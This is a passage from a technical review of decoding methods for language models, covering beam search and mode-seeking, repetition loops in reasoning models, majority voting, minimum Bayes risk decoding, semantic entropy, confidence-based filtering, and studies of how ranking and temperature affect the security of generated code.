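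Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case in which the mode does better than sampling. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, a sampled story contains ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. The most probable spelling of every word is still the correct one, so the mode has no errors. Searching for the mode removes mistakes that vary from one text to the next and favours texts that are always worded the same way. It would favour a stock refusal, but also insecure code that thousands of tutorials repeat word for word.

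### The model or the decision rule

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious error in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the decision to search for the mode, the most probable translation (known as maximum a posteriori, or MAP, decoding). They drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from systems translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, while beam search produced shorter texts whose word statistics were further from the training data.

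The samples also showed that the models spread their probability thinly. On test sentences, 1,000 samples together covered an average of 7% to 9% of the probability for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. The beam-search translation was among them for fewer than half of the German sentences and fewer than a tenth of the others. When an empty translation appeared at all, it appeared about once in the 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" and that a good rule for choosing a translation should use the whole distribution. A single random sample doesn't do that, and it scored worse than beam search on METEOR, another measure of translation quality, with an average of 22.4 on the test data compared with 28.6.

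Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argue instead, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), that the training objective itself gives too much probability to repetition and common words. They added a penalty for unwanted tokens to the objective, and models trained this way repeated themselves less under greedy decoding and beam search. This shows that training can make probable text better, but not that ordinary training misjudges how often bad text occurs.

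Neither view explains why a narrow beam works so well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, attribute its success to a bias that the search adds. They start from surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. For greedy decoding, the simplest case, they show that the method is equivalent to maximising

log P(text) − λ Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

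when λ is very large. The penalty falls on texts that take a surprising step in order to save probability later. Ending a translation before it begins is an extreme example.

In the cat example, λ = 0 gives the empty text. At λ = 1, the empty text scores −2.45, "The cat sleeps" scores −2.30, and "A cat sleeps", the beam-search answer, scores highest at −2.08. At λ = 2, "The cat sleeps", the greedy answer, scores highest. Meister and colleagues link the penalty to a theory from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their English-to-French tests, plain beam search fell from 36.42 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.66 at 500, while versions with penalties for uneven surprisal stayed above 35. The bias toward even information helps to produce fluent sentences of a sensible length, but it has no direct connection with whether a sentence is true or harmless.

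### How repetition feeds itself

An empty text has a high probability because it is short, and a repetitive text has one because each repeat lowers the probability only slightly. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each multiply a text's probability by 0.37, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each multiply it by about 10⁻³⁰.

Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They counted a passage of up to 200 tokens as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. By that test, 73.66% of passages from greedy decoding were repetitive, as were 28.94% from beam search with a width of 16 and 0.28% of human passages. The figure for plain sampling was 0.22%, which supports Eikema and Aziz, because it shows that loops were about as rare in the model's own distribution as in human writing and that the decoding method selected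 them. Wider beams seemed to reduce repetition largely because the texts were shorter. At a width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits that form inside the network. The two kinds are compatible, since repetitive training text also affects how those circuits develop.

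Truncation can then make a loop inescapable. Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.92. Plain sampling leaves the loop at that step 8% of the time. Under top-p with p = 0.9, that token alone reaches the threshold, so the program deletes every alternative. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calls such a position locked. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock the position. Under greedy decoding, a position locks whenever the loop's token is the most probable one.

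Chen and Wang had eleven models process sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were still locked at the end, with no chance of escaping the repetition. None were locked under plain sampling, but a very small chance of escape helps little. In 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit 59 times with its recommended settings, 53 times at T = 0.6 without truncation, and 24 times at T = 1.

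### Loops in reasoning models

Later post-trained models repeated themselves less, but the problem returned in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes that these models can repeat an argument as well as a phrase, so methods that look for repeated wording are less likely to catch the loops.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models competition mathematics problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%.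 OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Larger current systems may therefore loop rarely on routine questions but still loop on difficult ones.

Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to errors in learning, which they reproduced with a small network trained on walks through a graph. At a junction with five branches, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but a network that hasn't learned which branch is correct divides the 0.7 among all five, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore keeps returning to the start, even though the total probability of moving forward is 0.7. This splitting puts progress at a disadvantage, as it did refusals in the earlier five-answer example. The greedy network reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20%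 expected from random guessing.

In another version, all five branches were equally good guesses and the network only had to try them in turn. The network's small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same dead ends and succeeded 44% of the time. Sampling succeeded about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested.

Randomness helps the model leave a loop but doesn't teach it the right step. When the training walks for the harder task included some exploration, the network's walks at T = 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for heavily compressed models. Raising T from 0 to 0.6 cut loops in a two-bit version of Qwen3-32B from 28.8% to 18.0% of answers, but the equivalent 8-billion-parameter model nearly always looped or ran out of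 tokens at both settings.

### What developers recommend

Most developers of reasoning models advise users to set the temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) puts the usual recommendation between 0.6 and 1. Chen and Wang give the developer's settings for Qwen3-4B as T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. The choice of temperature can also affect accuracy. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 61.7% of a set of problems correctly under greedy decoding and 73.3% at T = 0.6.

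The recommended settings don't prevent all loops, as Qwen3-4B's 59 failures show. Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It can damage text where repetition is necessary. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that, under a strong penalty, wrote broken code and changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". One penalty that Chen and Wang tested, which targets repeated sequences, lowered accuracy in mathematics by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points.

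### When a missing answer is a safety failure

An empty reply is as safe as a refusal when someone asks for help with fraud, but not when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack. It can also give false information, for instance when a monitoring program treats an empty report as "no problems found".

Truncated text is more dangerous when it looks complete. A list of a patient's allergies with two thirds of the entries missing could do more harm than no list. A token limit can also cut off the warning at the end of a medical answer, or the part of a program that checks its input. In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, Qwen3-4B with its recommended settings produced an average of 34% of the items requested. Plain sampling produced 40%, so the token limit probably contributed to the shortfall along with the loops.

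*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) treats endless output as a security problem because it uses up computing time that other users need. Chen and Wang note that loops also occur inside tool calls, the text a model writes to operate other software. A loop there could leave a task half done, with only some of the files changed.

These failures can also distort safety tests. A judge that checks only for harmful content will pass an empty or endlessly repeating answer. A fair comparison of decoding methods therefore has to count finished, usable answers as well as harmful ones.

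## Choosing the answer that most samples agree on

A program can draw several ordinary samples and choose among them instead of searching for the most probable text. It can choose using only the model's outputs, either by scoring each sample by its token probabilities or by comparing the samples.

### Ranking by average log-probability

An autocomplete tool must often pick one suggestion without any tests to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, studied this problem using a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, with extra training on correct functions. They drew 100 samples at T = 0.8 for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Running the tests and picking a passing program whenever one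 existed would have solved 77.5%. So for a third of the problems, the top-ranked sample failed even though at least one of the other samples worked.

Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities, which favours short programs, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Ranking by the average can favour the repetitive loops that sampling was meant to avoid. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, examined 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Responses that never reached an answer had disproportionately high averages, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early.

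### Voting on final answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed counting answers instead. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The program draws m samples, extracts their final answers a₁ … aₘ, ignores the reasoning and returns the answer a with the largest count:

argmax over a of Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates the total probability of all the texts that reach it. Majority voting therefore estimates which answer is most likely overall, even if the single most likely text gives a different one.

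Voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 16.1% with beam search of width ten and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. Wang and colleagues also found that, for a GPT-3 model, returning the sample with the highest log-probability helped much less than voting over the same number of samples.

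### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A simple vote needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends the idea to free text by measuring how similar the samples are. The "risk" of a candidate, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) defines it, is its expected error under the model's distribution. Minimising expected error is equivalent to maximising expected similarity, so the program draws samples y₁ … yₙ and returns

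argmax over h of (1/n) Σ u(h, yⱼ)

where h is one of the candidates, usually the samples themselves, and u(h, yⱼ) is its similarity to sample j. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the most central sample. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to a majority vote, a connection that *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) also draws.

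The choice of u can decide whether the result is safe. In the five-answer example from the first section, the three refusal wordings have probabilities 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18, and the harmful answer has 0.36. With exact matching and enough samples, the harmful answer wins. Suppose instead that any two refusals have similarity s, and answers with different content have similarity 0. The most common refusal then scores 0.24 + 0.36s, so it beats the harmful answer if s is above one third. If the refusal and harmful labels were swapped, an s above one third would make a harmful answer win instead.

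*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that the utility function u typically measures sentence similarity. Such measures don't assess harm. Researchers can also compare programs by their outputs, but two programs may give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still share a security flaw.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning in order to measure uncertainty. Their program draws ten answers at T = 1 and asks a language model whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, both go into the same group. The semantic entropy is then

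−Σ P(c) ln P(c), with the sum running over every group c,

where P(c) is the group's share of the probability or, in a simpler version, its share of the samples. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten mean different things. The score doesn't choose an answer, but a system can decline to answer when it is high.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on 30 combinations of model and task, with tasks that included trivia, life-science questions and word problems. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy computed over wordings averaged 0.691. These figures are based on comparing answers to different questions rather than drafts of the same answer.

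### Two votes worked by hand

Suppose someone asks what to put on a fresh burn. The correct answer is cool water, and butter is a common but wrong folk remedy. Two models each give ten answers.

| Answer | Well-informed model | Misinformed model |
|---|---|---|
| "Butter" | 4 | 7 |
| "Put butter on it" | 0 | 2 |
| "Cool running water" | 3 | 1 |
| "Hold it under a cool tap" | 2 | 0 |
| "Rinse it with cool water" | 1 | 0 |

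The well-informed model's most common wording is "Butter", with four votes. Once the program groups the answers by meaning, cool water wins by six votes to four. For the misinformed model, grouping changes nothing, and butter wins by nine to one.

The semantic entropy is 0.67 for the well-informed model and 0.33 for the misinformed one. A system that answers only when entropy is below 0.5 would withhold the correct advice and give the wrong advice.

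Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, so voting raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. For example, if there are only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote over eleven samples is right 75% of the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right only 25% of the time.

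In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised the chance of a correct answer a great deal on a minority of questions. Both models are small and the questions are hard for them, so voting probably hurts on a much smaller share of questions where a model is usually right.

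### Selecting by confidence

Newer methods try to improve on a plain vote by measuring how sure the model was while it wrote each sample. Kang and colleagues define self-certainty as

−(1/(nV)) Σ Σ log(V × p(j))

where the sums run over the n positions in the text and the V tokens in the vocabulary, and p(j) is the probability of token j at that position. The score is 0 when every token is equally likely and rises as the probability gathers on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.12, while 0.97 and three of 0.01 score 2.08. Unlike log-probability, the score at each position doesn't depend on which token the program actually drew.

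On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.96% with greedy decoding. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 samples raised this to 56.70%, but a majority vote reached 63.40%. Kang and colleagues combined the two by giving the sample ranked r out of N by self-certainty (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes. With p = 1.2, this scored 64.10%, only 0.7 points more than the plain vote. Self-certainty is more useful for writing code, where samples rarely match and voting is impractical. There it beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

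Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report larger gains from a method called DeepConf. It uses a similar score, computed over only the most probable tokens at each position. Averaging over a whole text can hide a short stretch of faulty reasoning, so DeepConf uses the score from only part of the text, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the window with the lowest score. It then discards the lowest-scoring samples and takes a weighted vote among the rest.

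The table shows the percentage of correct answers for single samples, a plain vote over 512 samples, and a vote among the 10% of those samples with the most confident endings. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
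| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek-8B's gain there was about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss was about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being confident in wrong answers. They suggest keeping 90% of the samples as a safer option, though the results usually differ little from those of a plain vote. Their method also saves computing time, because a program can stop generating a sample once its confidence drops too low. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut the number of tokens by 84.7% with no loss of accuracy.

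The gains came from discarding samples, since weighting all 512 votes by average confidence barely changed the scores. This fits the weak results for weighted voting described earlier. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) also found no significant gain from weighting in 280 comparisons with eight samples per question, but did not test discarding samples.

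Confidence in the final answer is a particularly poor guide. Bahuguna found that when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave that sample's answer at least 700 million times the probability of the next best option. By the time the model states its answer, its reasoning has already settled it. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when the model's reasoning mode was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

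### Errors that every sample shares

Low agreement is a warning sign because a model that doesn't know an answer often guesses differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect these arbitrary errors, and they say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so semantic entropy could not detect a growing share of the remaining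 errors.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.4. Among questions that produced hallucinations, between 39% (on ambiguous trivia) and 99% (on summaries of financial texts) had all their samples in one group, and so had a semantic entropy of zero. Token probabilities helped to flag some of these cases, but between 21% and 56% of them, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the typical correct answer.

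Reasoning leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct, but makes the remaining errors more likely to agree. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to a question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons of dataset and model size, including from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. It also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

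Asking a different model can expose some shared errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Models make the same errors more often on multiple-choice questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

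### Tests on harm

Most of this evidence concerns correctness. Farquhar et al., Kang et al. and Fu et al. all measured whether answers were right, so their results don't show whether semantic entropy, self-certainty or DeepConf reduces harmful output. *SafeLawBench* (2025) comes closer to safety, with questions about safety law. Majority voting raised average accuracy for 18 of 20 models, but that doesn't show whether the models would refuse to help someone break the law.

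Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested more directly whether voting reduces harm. They wrote and collected 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. Without reference material, 34 models made these high-risk errors in 12.0% of cases on average. The researchers then tried majority voting on some of the models, mostly with 20 samples per question, and the safety measures changed by at most one percentage point. Giving the models a short explanation written by clinicians who knew the correct answer cut the rate of high-risk errors to 2.6%. No real system would have such an explanation, but the contrast suggests that the models lacked information that more samples could not supply.

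Low agreement was also a weak sign of a high-risk error. On a scale where 100 means that every sample chose the same option, the models averaged 94.9 on correct answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors.

These results come from a test in which every sample must choose an option. Voting could have a larger effect on harmful requests, where a model may refuse in one sample and comply in the next. Suppose a program sorts every answer into "harmful" or "refusal" and goes with the majority of eleven samples. A 1% chance of harm per sample would fall to about one in two billion, because at least six of the eleven would have to be harmful. But a 60% chance would rise to 75%.

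## Insecure code: ranked suggestions and temperature

A programming assistant that ranks its own suggestions can be used to test directly whether the most likely completion is the safest. In 2021, GitHub Copilot was a technical preview built on OpenAI's Codex models. As a programmer typed, it displayed the suggestion with the highest confidence score and listed the others on request. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) measured how often these suggestions were vulnerable and whether the top-ranked one was.

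### Copilot's top suggestion

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios, each an incomplete program in which an obvious solution could contain a particular vulnerability. They asked Copilot for 25 options per scenario at its default settings, which GitHub did not disclose. After removing duplicates and programs that would not compile, they checked the rest only for the vulnerability that the scenario was designed to test. They did much of the checking with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known weaknesses in source code, and inspected the other programs by hand. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the flaw, and they did not check whether it did what the prompt asked.

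Copilot labelled its confidence score "mean prob". One of its maintainers described this as an aggregate of the probabilities of all the tokens in a suggestion, but the researchers had no exact formula. Some scores were above 0.9, which suggests that the score is an average of the token probabilities rather than their product.

The main experiment used 54 scenarios in C and Python. Another 17 were variations on a single database task, and 18 involved designing computer hardware in Verilog.

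| Scenarios | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable top suggestions | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, C | 258 of 513 (50.3%) | 13 of 25 (52.0%) | 12.7 |
| Main experiment, Python | 219 of 571 (38.4%) | 11 of 29 (37.9%) | 12.0 |
| Main experiment, total | 477 of 1,084 (44.0%) | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 24.7 |
| Database variations | 152 of 407 (37.3%) | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | 6.4 |
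| Hardware | 56 of 198 (28.3%) | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 5.4 |
| All scenarios | 685 of 1,689 (40.6%) | 35 of 89 (39.3%) | 36.5 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many vulnerable programs to expect from choosing one option at random in each scenario. It is the sum of each scenario's share of vulnerable options. Random choice would have produced about 36.5 vulnerable programs, and Copilot's ranking produced 35. In the main experiment, random picks would typically vary by about three scenarios in either direction, so the test can't rule out a small benefit or harm from the ranking. But the result fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that probability barely predicts which of several answers to the same question is correct.

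The top suggestion usually matched the majority of the options. In the main experiment, it was vulnerable in 16 of the 20 scenarios where most options were vulnerable, and in seven of the 33 where most were safe. A majority vote between safe and vulnerable options would therefore have done slightly better than the ranking, but it requires knowing which options are vulnerable.

Some vulnerable suggestions had very high scores. One scored 0.96 although it used a block of memory without checking that the system had supplied it. All 24 options for that task had the same flaw, so no ranking could have helped. Another scored 0.93 although it could show more of a user's social security number than the last four digits the web page was meant to show. In a scenario about reading data sent by a user, only 5 of 19 options were vulnerable, but some of those had relatively high scores and one ranked first.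 The ranking did help in some cases. When the task was to run a network command on an address supplied by a user, 15 of 23 options were vulnerable, but the top one was safe.

Pearce and colleagues removed duplicates, so a program that Copilot would repeatedly generate counts only once. These figures therefore don't give the rate of flaws under plain sampling.

### The effect of the surrounding code

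The database variations show that the likely completion can easily change from safe to unsafe. The task was to remove an email address from a mailing list, and the vulnerability was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 options were vulnerable. When Pearce and colleagues added a safely written database function to the same file, none of the 18 valid options was vulnerable. When they added an unsafe function instead, 17 of 18 were vulnerable, including the top-ranked one.

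Copilot's confidence score rose in both cases. A high score therefore reflected how well the suggestion matched the rest of the file, whether or not the file was secure. Asking for secure code had less effect than showing an example of it. Adding "in a secure manner" to the comment describing the task raised the number of vulnerable options from 6 to 10, and replacing "remove" with "delete" produced a vulnerable top suggestion.

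Old code in the training data is another source of unsafe completions. In one scenario, Copilot had to write code that stored users' passwords in scrambled form, and 18 of 20 options were vulnerable, often because they used a scrambling method called MD5. Programmers once considered MD5 secure, and much unmaintained code still uses it. When the prompt loaded bcrypt, a library for storing passwords safely, only 5 of 21 options were vulnerable, but the top suggestion was one of them.

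*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment, using the same list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses as Pearce and colleagues. It advises developers to run automatic and manual security checks before accepting Copilot's suggestions. It also cites a study that found more than 2,000 passwords and other credentials in code generated by Copilot, which could reproduce secrets from its training data. Probable text can be unsafe in this way too, since a memorised password can be a very likely completion.

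### Token probabilities as a warning sign

A model's confidence might still indicate which programs need a security review, even if its most confident suggestion isn't the safest. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 20 programs for each of 100 security-related Python tasks at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, or 36,000 programs in total. A program counted as secure only if it passed every functional test and resisted every attack in a second set of tests.

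The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted programs into ten groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |share secure in group i − average confidence in group i|

where nᵢ is the number of programs in group i and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches the results perfectly, and 1 is the worst possible value. When the confidence came from token probabilities, the ECE was between 0.79 and 0.81 for the two models whose token probabilities were available, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash.

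This error is large because the confidence score reflects how predictable a program's tokens are, and most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before, even in a program with a serious flaw. At T = 0, the scores averaged between about 0.95 and 0.98, while only 14.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 16.5% of Gemini's were secure. Reviewing only the programs that scored below 0.8 would have missed nearly all the insecure ones. At T = 0, 85.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure, and 85.0% were both insecure and scored at least 0.8.

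But poorly calibrated scores can still discriminate between secure and insecure programs. Suppose two out of ten programs are secure and have scores of 0.98 and 0.97, while four insecure ones score 0.95 and the other four 0.92. The average score is 0.943 and the share of secure programs is 0.2, so the ECE is 0.743. Yet every secure program scores higher than every insecure one, so a threshold of 0.96 would separate them. If all ten programs had a score of 0.2 instead, the ECE would be 0 and the scores would be useless for choosing between them. Siddiq and colleagues don't report an AUROC or another measure of ranking, so their results don't show whether token probabilities could help reviewers decide what to read first. Token probabilities did help to pick out right answers in the multiple-choice tests by Plaut and colleagues.

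One of the other confidence scores in the study looks almost perfect, with an ECE near 0, because it is calculated from the same test results it is compared with. Siddiq and colleagues call it "sampling-based consistency" and define it as the share of a task's 20 programs that pass the security tests. If five of the 20 pass, each program gets a confidence of 0.25. Unlike the voting methods in the previous section, this score requires the test results in advance, and it can't distinguish between programs written for the same task.

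The researchers also asked each model to state how likely its program was to be secure. These estimates were better calibrated than token probabilities but still too optimistic, with an ECE of about 0.46 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 to 0.26 for Gemini. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to list possible vulnerabilities first, its calibration error fell from 0.55 at T = 0 to less than 0.1 at the highest temperatures, even though the share of secure programs fell slightly over the same range.

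### Four tests of temperature

The largest reported effect of temperature comes from *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They tested eight code models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on 81 Python prompts likely to produce vulnerabilities. Each model wrote one program per prompt at each of six temperatures, with top-k set to 50 and top-p to 0.95. A program counted as secure if it compiled and passed a set of scanners that check code without running it. The average secure rate of the unmodified models rose from 33.3% at T = 0 to 67.6% at T = 1. Lee and colleagues recommend temperatures of 0.8 to 1 for most models with at least 7 billion parameters.

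Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite in *DEEPGUARD*. Their method, DeepGuard, trains a code model on pairs of programs that do the same thing, one vulnerable and one secure, and then raises the scores of tokens associated with secure code while the model writes. With Seed-Coder-8B, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct from 68.94% to 80.71%.

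In the experiment by Siddiq and colleagues, temperature made little difference to the secure rate, which stayed between 12.2% and 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini, between 16.4% and 17.3% for Gemini, and between 5.4% and 6.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next had their lowest secure rates at T = 1, but by small margins.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security company IOActive, covers the most models. It tests 20, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at five temperatures. The prompts ask for ordinary software and don't mention security. Automated detectors give each program two points if it has adequate protection, one if the protection is incomplete and none if it is vulnerable. Depending on the model, scores at the best and worst temperatures differed by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

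| Study | Models | Requirement | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 8 unmodified code models, average | compiles and passes scanners | 33.3% (T = 0) | 67.6% (T = 1) |
| Huang and colleagues | Seed-Coder-8B with DeepGuard | passes functional tests and a scanner | 80.7% (T = 0.1) | 68.9% (T = 0.8) |
| Siddiq and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | passes functional and attack tests | 14.5% (T = 0) | 12.2% (T = 1) |
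| Siddiq and colleagues | Gemini-2.0-Flash | passes functional and attack tests | 16.5% (T = 0) | 16.4% (T = 1) |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | passes functional and attack tests | 6.7% (T = 0) | 5.4% (T = 1) |
| Flood | 20 models, average | satisfies security detectors | 58.0% (T = 0) | 58.6% (T = 1) |

The tasks and requirements differ between rows, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. Flood calls temperature a security parameter, and 17 of the 20 models did score higher at T = 1 than at T = 0, but the average gain was only 0.6 points. In the same report, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex application, so the software around a model can affect its score far more than temperature does.

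Flood also names a best temperature for each model, but such small differences may be due to chance. In a separate test that ran each model five times at T = 1, a model's best and worst scores differed by an average of 6.65 points. That test seems to have used different or fewer prompts, since its scores were mostly higher, so the main results may be less noisy. Some of the published figures also conflict. StarCoder2, for example, scores 65% at T = 1 in one table and 70.92% in another.

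### When broken code counts as secure

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies treat programs that don't work. A scanner finds no vulnerability in an empty function, so a setting that produces more useless code can appear safer. If a study counts a program as secure only when it also works, a setting that produces more working code will score higher even if its working programs have flaws just as often.

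The DeepGuard experiment allows these two effects to be separated. In the table below, the last column is the difference between the first two.

| Temperature | Correct programs | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs | Correct but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77.65% | 68.94% | 88.79% | 8.71% |
| 0.4 | 82.24% | 74.71% | 90.84% | 7.53% |
| 0.1 | 86.59% | 80.71% | 93.21% | 5.88% |

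If the secure share of correct programs had stayed at 88.79%, the increase in correct programs alone would have raised the combined rate to 76.9%, which accounts for about eight of the 11.77 points. The other four came from fewer flaws among the correct programs. Lower temperature therefore made this model's working code more secure, but by less than 11.77 points.

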